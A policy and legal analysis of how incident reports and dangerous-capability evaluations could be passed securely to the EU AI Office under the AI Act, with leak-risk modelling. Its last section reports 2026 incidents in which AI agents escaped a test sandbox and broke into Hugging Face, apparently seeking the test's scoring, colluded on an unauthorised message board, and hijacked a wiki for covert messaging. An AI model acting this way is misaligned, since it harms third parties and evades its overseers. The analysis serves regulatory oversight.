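# Passing AI incident and dangerous-capability data from non-EU countries to the EU's AI regulator: security risks and safeguards

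## What is reported, who passes it on, and how it could cause harm

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The Commission set it up in January 2024, some months before the EU's AI Act came into force, according to the OECD's entry *EU AI Office* (2026). According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from a model's maker, get access to the model for testing, order the maker to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

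To use those powers well, its staff need to know what a model has done and what it could do. Most of the evidence comes from third countries, EU law's term for countries outside the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have their headquarters outside the EU, as does the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the institute and the AI Office, counted 16 models that the institute had evaluated by March 2025 and none that the AI Office had.

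A description of a flaw that is detailed enough to help someone fix it often also helps others exploit it.

### Three kinds of data

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use, and the AI Act's is fairly narrow. A "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. Such an event could be reportable in California but not in the EU, in which case the AI Office would learn of it only if someone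 chose to pass it on.

The best-known example dates from July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the Commission's reporting template, a company gives the dates, identifies the product, and answers two open questions about what went wrong and what the likely cause was. The cause would interest an attacker most, because a full answer would explain how the models got out and which weakness let them into Hugging Face's systems. Until the companies had closed those gaps, that answer would have been close to a set of instructions for repeating the attack.

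Post-deployment monitoring means collecting data on how a model behaves and how people use it after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists data points that governments could ask for, including the volume of requests to a model from each industry. These figures might show that operators of critical infrastructure rely heavily on a few AI systems for one task, and a regulator could then press them to spread the risk. A saboteur could use the same figures to identify which system to disable or manipulate to hit many operators at once.

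Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would greatly help an attacker, such as breaking into networks. The British AI Security Institute has reported that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker would learn little from that finding alone, but more from the method behind it, because evaluators often need special techniques to bring out a dangerous ability. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that whoever obtained the tasks and techniques could use them to bring out the same ability outside a test. Detailed results carry some of the same risk, because they can point a rival or an attacker towards research that had not looked promising.

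### The routes to the AI Office

Foreign companies can report directly to the regulator. The AI Act requires makers of systemic-risk models (those that it treats as capable of large-scale harm) to report serious incidents, and Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. This route does not always work so well. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident, "RubyGems", and was in contact with the company but had no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*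 (2026).

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, also share information with one another. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 that their institutes would exchange information on the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) goes further by providing for sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The EU is not a member. Sharing can be tightly limited even between close allies. Under the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, the two countries have no authority to share classified, sensitive or protected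 information.

The AI Office and these institutes belong to a wider body, which the Australian Government now calls the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But an institute can share only the information it has, and the British one has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. If companies come to believe that test results will be passed to a regulator in Brussels, they will have one more reason to withhold access.

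The remaining route is for a foreign government to relay to the AI Office what it has itself collected. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a standing channel for passing on incident reports, monitoring data or dangerous-capability results in this way. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the British institute and the AI Office open regular channels for incidents reported in either jurisdiction, with a guide to interpretation because the two sides may define "incident" differently. For evaluation results, they suggested starting with a memorandum of understanding. They would still have each side separately monitor the most sensitive incidents, such as a cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is the kind of event the AI Office has been asking about in 2026.

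Existing agreements do not set up a channel for passing this data to the EU. The closest is an arrangement between Singapore and the EU. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, says it covers expertise, best practices and joint testing of general-purpose models, but does not mention incident reports. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) records a promise made in December 2025 to "deepen bilateral engagement" between the Canadian institute and the AI Office, with the details left for later. The EU has also backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

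Companies have made more progress in sharing information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the six companies named above, agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing with governments as something the Forum is still exploring.

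### Where a report can escape

The risk begins when companies collect the data. To reconstruct an incident, a company has to keep records of what users typed, what an AI agent did and what permissions it had. Stein and colleagues observe that users put personal details into their prompts. Removing names does not fully protect those users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data.

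A report can leak in transit if an intruder intercepts it or the sender addresses it to the wrong person. When a government relays a company's report, it adds a second transfer, which involves other staff and machines.

Storage lasts much longer. The Commission treats incident reporting as a staged process, so a first report may contain little about causes, while the final one sets out the root cause, though the company may have fixed the flaw by then. A regulator's archive also brings together the weaknesses of many competing companies, so a thief could get them all in a single break-in.

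When a recipient passes information on to someone else, the original sender has a harder time seeing it. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that giving sensitive information to more people than necessary increases its "attack surface", the number of places where an intruder could get at it. Some onward sharing is routine. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office presented a stocktaking of AI incidents in November 2026 to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose two newly elected chairs come from a civil-society group and an analytics company. Nothing suggests that it included confidential detail, but a foreign government would want to know where such summaries come from and who checks them. Intelligence services manage onward sharing through originator control, the rule that whoever supplied information must agree before anyone passes it on.

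Finally, data can be exposed because the law requires its disclosure. A court may order a holder to produce a document, or a journalist may request it under rules on public access. Encryption and staff vetting don't prevent this, so the sender's only real protection is to find out beforehand what the recipient's law exempts from disclosure.

### Information hazards, and who would exploit them

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Among the forms it distinguishes, a data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable developer. An attention hazard can arise even from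 public information, because a defender's list of worries narrows an attacker's search through countless ways to do harm.

An editor who deletes the working exploit from an incident report removes the data hazard, but the fact that a certain model escaped a certain kind of test environment may still be an idea hazard. Heavy secrecy can also be risky. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

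Criminals would mostly want exploits they could use before anyone repairs the flaw. A hostile state can wait longer and has more uses for the material. It could study evaluation methods or work out which services depend on which model. Thurnherr singles out the danger that detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies could help a state steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so catch up with the companies that built it. Commercial rivals could benefit from the data without intending any harm. They could use usage figures by sector or region to find gaps in the market, and test results from an unreleased model to learn what it can do.

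The receiving state could itself cause harm if it used a reported flaw for spying. This is different from a regulator fining a company over an incident report, which is part of the regulator's job even if the company counts the fine as a harm. The AI Office is not an intelligence service, but EU member states have such services, and a third country cannot assume that its reports will not be passed on to them. Thurnherr and colleagues list the two institutions' relationships with their defence agencies among the differences to account for in any cooperation.

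### How fast the risk grows

A simple model illustrates how each extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. Suppose *n* organisations hold the same report, and each leaks it with probability *p* over some period, independently of the others. The chance that none leaks it is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

| Holders (*n*) | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
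| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 28 | 3% | 25% | 76% |

Three holders could be the company, the government that relays its report, and the AI Office. Twenty-eight could be the AI Office and one authority in each of the 27 member states. The values of *p* are illustrative, and the model leaves out at least three important factors.

Some holders are more careful than others. If two holders each have a 1% chance of leaking and a third has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one leaks is about 22%, nearly as high as with 28 holders at 1% each. Finding the weak holder can therefore help reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of holders.

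Leaks can also have a common cause. If many authorities run the same faulty software, one attack may expose all of them. Because these leaks tend to happen together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak for a given *p*. But the shared fault also raises *p* for every authority that runs the software.

The third omission is time. A flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once it is patched. Suppose the 1% is a yearly risk, spread evenly over the year, and the patch takes 30 days. The chance that any of the 28 holders leaks the flaw before it is patched is then about 2.3%, which is less than the three holders' risk over a full year. Waiting to share a flaw until it is patched can therefore be a better safeguard than dropping 25 recipients. Waiting helps much less with evaluation methods, which may stay useful against the next model.

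### The cost of staying silent

The formula accounts for leaks but not for the harm done when people who need a warning don't get it. If a company tells nobody about a flaw in widely used software, its other users stay undefended, and an attacker may well find the flaw without any leak. Thurnherr, who would keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies out of the wider network of institutes, concedes that such reports could help other countries prepare for the misuse of a stolen model. The Frontier Model Forum describes another failure, in which a warning never reaches those who most need it because nobody was assigned to receive it. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so its warnings against broad reporting duties should be read with some caution, but here it is arguing for more sharing.

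There is some evidence from other industries that reporting is worthwhile. Stein and colleagues report that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. They also find that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

In the model, one more holder adds *p*(1−*p*)^*n* to the chance of a leak, which is a little less than *p*. This suggests that sharing with a recipient makes sense if the harm it can prevent is greater than about *p* times the damage a leak would do. Sharing is therefore often justified with a cybersecurity agency that can warn the operators of an affected system within hours, but not with an office that would only file the report.

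## What the EU AI Act lets the AI Office receive, protect and exchange

The risk of a report leaking from the AI Office depends partly on the law that binds its staff. The AI Act sets out what companies must send the Office, how staff must protect it and when they may pass it on. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for companies and member states' authorities, so the rules are a poor fit for reports that non-EU governments volunteer.

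### Two reporting duties

Article 55(1)(c) requires the makers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The exact deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. A company that has not signed must still report, but it can show compliance in another way.

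Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products, such as software for recruitment or for identifying people by their faces, rather than the models inside them. Their makers report incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products already on sale) in the member state where the incident happened. They normally have 15 days, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One event can trigger both reporting duties if a high-risk product runs on a systemic-risk model. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* advises companies subject to both duties to align the two reporting processes.

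In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole charge of certain AI systems, including some built on general-purpose models, and that makers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents directly to it. The law also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports for some time, but Article 55 already applies. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the Article 55 duty.

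The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not include cybersecurity breaches, although the Code lists them as reportable. If a model broke into a network without causing any of the harms in the Act's definition, a signatory to the Code would have five days to report it, but a company that had not signed could argue that it owed no report. Article 2(8) also excludes testing before a model's release from the Act, a point in dispute over the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

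### The template and its deadlines

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published its template for Article 55 reports on 4 November 2025, and the template's fields follow the Code. The table uses act legal's list of nine items. The risk ratings are a judgement of how much each answer would help an attacker while the weakness is still open, and are not part of the template.

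| Field | In the first report? | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Yes | Low | A missing end date suggests that the problem continues |
| Harm and who suffered it | Yes | Medium | Can identify an exposed target |
| Chain of events | Yes | High | Can describe the route of an attack |
| Model involved | Yes | Low | Useful mainly in combination with other fields |
| Material showing the model's involvement | Yes | Medium | Can reveal which logs exist and who holds them |
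| Company's response, taken or planned | Yes | High | A planned fix is one that is not yet in place |
| Action recommended to authorities | Yes | Medium | Can indicate who else is vulnerable |
| Root cause, including the inputs used and the safeguards that failed | No | High | Can amount to instructions for repeating the incident |
| Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | No | High | Can point to other methods that almost worked |

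The time allowed for the first report depends on the harm. The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets these limits:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights

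The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine fields, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. Its first report is due by 6 March and its first update by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. The explanation of the root cause only has to be complete in the final report, but each update must include any further information the company has by then. If its engineers understood the flaw by 3 April, the AI Office would receive their explanation 17 days before the fix.

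The Code treats an incident as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks from its own model. Even then, a prompt that got round that model's safeguards may still work on a competitor's model.

A recipient also needs to know how far an investigation has got. The European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has a box for marking a report as initial, follow-up or final. The law firm act legal suggests that the template for general-purpose models lacks a clear equivalent. Without one, an official reading an old report may not be able to tell whether the flaw it describes has been fixed.

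### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Article 78 governs what happens to information once the authorities have it. The July 2026 amendments did not change it, and according to Holistic AI's *Article 78*, the text has stayed the same since its adoption.

Paragraph 1, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect:

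- trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code
- the effective enforcement of the Act, for example during an inspection
- public and national security interests
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- information classified under EU or national law

"National security interests" may not include those of a country outside the EU. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, describes the aim as cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level", which suggests that they do not. "National law" in EU legislation normally means the law of a member state, so a British or American secrecy marking would probably not bring a document under the last item either. A report about a flaw in a company's product would usually count as confidential business information, but a foreign government's analysis of its own power grid might not.

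Article 78 restricts what authorities do with information after they receive it, but gives companies no right to withhold information from them. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) nevertheless complains that Article 78 permits "defensive opacity", and criticises the Act for failing to separate public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk and using their powers. They must have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. But the necessity test applies only to what officials request, so a foreign government that volunteers data must decide for itself what to leave out. The paragraph also names no security standard and no date for deletion. An official could keep a report for years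 by arguing that it helps to assess later models.

Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. When police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger security, nobody may disclose the information without first consulting the authority that supplied it and the organisation using the AI system. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the supplying authority must also be consulted in other cases. These exchanges exclude operational data that could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

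The strictest protection covers systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities have developed themselves. The technical documentation for these systems stays on the authorities' premises. Market surveillance authorities can consult it immediately or obtain a copy on request, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. A foreign government might want the same treatment for a detailed evaluation, but Article 78 does not entitle it to ask for that.

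Under paragraph 4, the first three paragraphs do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, or anyone's duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. If a foreign government told the AI Office about a flaw that threatened European hospitals, Article 78 would therefore not stop an authority with a duty to warn the hospitals from doing so, even if the sender wanted to wait for a patch. Senders should expect this, though it may well be the right outcome for the hospitals.

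Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. A web search found no such arrangement concluded by early December 2026, but the search was not exhaustive and officials may not have published one.

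The AI Office could accept a foreign report without a confidentiality arrangement, because nothing in Article 78 makes receipt depend on one. But the lack of an arrangement would limit what the Office could send back. A British official who passed on an incident report could not count on seeing the Office's confidential file about the same model. AI safety institutes face a further obstacle because Article 78(5) refers to "regulatory authorities". Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart, CAISI, is a regulator, so it is uncertain whether either could use that paragraph directly.

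### Who controls a foreign government's report

Article 78 does not give a foreign government originator control. The consultation rule in paragraph 3 covers information from "national competent authorities", which the Act defines as authorities designated under its own system. Even for those authorities, the rule requires only consultation, so the recipient can disclose the information despite an objection. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products adopted in the same year, has a stronger rule. In the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, disclosure requires the "prior agreement" of the market surveillance authority that supplied the information. That protection does not extend to foreign governments either, but it shows that a consent rule is possible in EU product law.

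A foreign government could still negotiate a consent requirement in an arrangement under paragraph 5. The Act requires an adequate level of confidentiality and leaves the details to the parties. The main limit is that an arrangement between administrations cannot override EU legislation, so the Commission could promise to ask before sharing a report with a member state, but not to withhold a report it has a legal duty to disclose.

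Without such a promise, the sender has little say over who reads the report. Legally, it would be dealing with the Commission itself, because the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission could pass the report to national authorities that need it to apply the Act. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify products. As of March 2026, the Commission's public list showed a contact point for only eight of the 27 states, so a foreign official would have struggled to identify even the first authority that might receive a report in the other 19.

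Several other groups advise the Commission, including the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, and a scientific panel of independent experts. Their members have no automatic right to see every incident report. But Article 78 does not restrict a report to named people or to staff with security clearance, except in the police and migration cases described above.

Article 2(3) makes it even harder to predict who will see a report, because it says the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body exercises them. For example, a country's intelligence service might use national law to demand details of an unpatched flaw from the market surveillance authority there. Article 78 would still require the authority to protect confidentiality, but the government could argue that the Act cannot limit its national-security powers. It is unclear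 whether that argument would succeed.

The same article excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The word "exclusively" keeps most widely sold models within the Act, even if an army also uses them. But if a model fails inside a purely military system, its maker could argue that the incident falls outside the Act.

### When a report becomes evidence

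A report is more exposed to disclosure if the Commission uses it to fine a company, because the company's right to defend itself includes seeing the evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, sets out the procedure. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company receives the documents mentioned in them, with confidential passages removed. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company can normally see the whole file without redactions. They may not show it to the company, and the Commission can make them read it on its premises. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the document's supplier more than it would help the defence.

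The technology trade association CCIA Europe, in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), called the draft version of this access "overly broad and disproportionate". The final regulation still provides for unredacted access. The objection serves companies' interest in keeping their secrets from rivals' advisers, but it also applies to a foreign government's report.

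Such a report may be exempt from the right of access, which does not cover confidential information from the member states' authorities or from "other competent authorities". The regulation does not define that term, but a foreign regulator might qualify. A safety institute with no regulatory powers would have a weaker claim. Even if the report is exempt, the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

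People and organisations that voluntarily supply documents for such proceedings are taken to agree to this access. They can ask the Commission to treat a passage as confidential, but it can overrule them. It must give them a week to object, then wait at least another week after notifying them of its decision before disclosing the passage. That leaves time to go to court, but may not be long enough to fix a flaw the passage describes.

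A foreign government can reduce this risk by offering its report as a lead rather than as evidence. The AI Office could then use its own powers to demand the underlying facts from the company and build its case on the company's answers. The report might remain in the file, but the Commission would have less reason to cite it.

### Requests from the public

Journalists and campaigners can also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on public access. It gives citizens and residents a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it received from others. Article 78 contains no express exemption from that law.

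Under the access law, the Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, whatever the public interest in releasing it. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of inspections and investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

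A foreign government's incident report could fall under several of these exceptions at once. The international relations exception is likely to be the most useful, because the sender can explain that disclosure would make it stop sharing. The Commission must consult an outside supplier of a document unless it is already clear whether the document should be released, but the supplier cannot simply veto the release.

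This law gives originators real control only over sensitive documents classified as confidential, secret or top secret. The Commission needs the originator's consent to release these documents or even list them in its public register, including when they come from third countries. In *Sison v Council* (2007), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the states that had supplied such documents could also keep their identities secret. The document must carry a recognised classification, so an ordinary email marked "confidential" does not qualify. In practice, recognition usually requires a separate EU agreement on classified information.

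### What companies may black out

The Code of Practice has separate rules on what companies may leave out of their reports. These rules matter because companies send much of the dangerous-capability data directly to the AI Office rather than through a government. Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory sends the Office a Model Report with all the evaluation results relevant to the model's risks. The report describes the tests and the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

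The company must provide the report without redactions, unless "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require them. An American company could therefore remove a passage that American national-security law forbids it to share. The Code does not require it to identify the law or describe what is missing, so the AI Office may find it hard to tell whether the law required the redaction. By contrast, the summaries that companies publish can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a model's safeguards.

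Companies may redact incident reports, by contrast, only as far as necessary to comply with "other Union law", and the Code makes no exception for the national-security laws of a third country. It allows companies to report late in exceptional circumstances, but that does not determine what they may leave out.

Suppose the American government classified the details of how a model broke into a power company's network. The model's maker could black out those details in its Model Report, but doing the same in its incident report would depart from the Code. The Code is voluntary, so this would not in itself break EU law. Article 55 would still require the maker to report relevant information, and the Commission could investigate whether it had. The American government could resolve the conflict by permitting the disclosure, or by passing the details directly to the AI Office on terms agreed in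 advance.

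## OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents of 2026 before the AI Office

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems or used outside websites without permission. The companies told the AI Office about some of these incidents before they became public. In another case, outside researchers published the story first, and a week later OpenAI had still not sent a formal report.

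### What reached the AI Office, and when

The first incident to become public was the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI's explanation was that the models expected to find the test's solutions at Hugging Face.

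Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It told law enforcement and published a security notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI has said that it became aware of the problem only after that notice. It named its own models as the cause on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Article 55 puts the duty to report on the model's maker. In this case the maker could have traced the agents but had not noticed the attack, while the victim already had records of it.

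Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The attack on Hugging Face was already public by 16 July, so the officials presumably meant that OpenAI told them before its part in the attack became public. If so, the Commission heard from OpenAI within five days of Hugging Face's notice. The Code of Practice also sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

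On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials expected more information from OpenAI and Anthropic and left open whether they would follow up formally. They mentioned briefings, but it is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report.

Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* dates the incident to the spring, but OpenAI did not confirm it until 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

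Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Reuters wrote that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed that an incident report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, both follow Reuters, so neither is independent confirmation. If Reuters is right, the missing date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leadership had apparently known about the incident for some time.

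The case of RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software, became public on 11 September. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A week later, the AI Office still had no formal report. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

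GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the year's incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) likewise says that companies decide what to report, when and how.

### The requests for information

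The AI Office first used its new powers in August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the 26th that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received information requests from the European Commission in August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists them, but the Commission named no recipients at the time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. The Commission describes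 these informal talks as its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. By October, Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

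Euronews reported that the AI Office had judged the voluntary documents insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have said publicly what was missing, but its later questions offer some clues. According to Uuk, a spokesperson said in November that the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

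A formal request puts more pressure on a company than an informal talk does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Act allows fines for failing to answer a formal request or for giving incomplete or misleading information in response. That penalty does not apply to documents a company volunteers.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

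### Did the companies have to report?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test began internally and ended on another company's servers, and lawyers disagree about the legal consequences.

Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal, OpenAI had not released the model, and Article 55 applies to makers of models that are on the market. Küsters considers this a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives Küsters's reading some support. As Huxiu points out, it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

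The exception for real-world testing may not cover an agent's escape. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies with the rules. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so the definition fits an escape badly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, focuses instead on the exemption's purpose. Uuk told MLex (2026) that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world.

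In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's duty to report may depend on which of the models involved had been released. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. But another, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, according to DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. The exemption covers only testing before release, so it should not protect OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might then have had to report that model's part in the attack, which would have been hard to do without describing the rest. Whether the exemption covers Anthropic's incidents likewise depends on whether the company had already released the Claude models it was testing.

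Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If only unreleased models had taken part, for example, Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm, but the argument for a duty to report it would have been much weaker.

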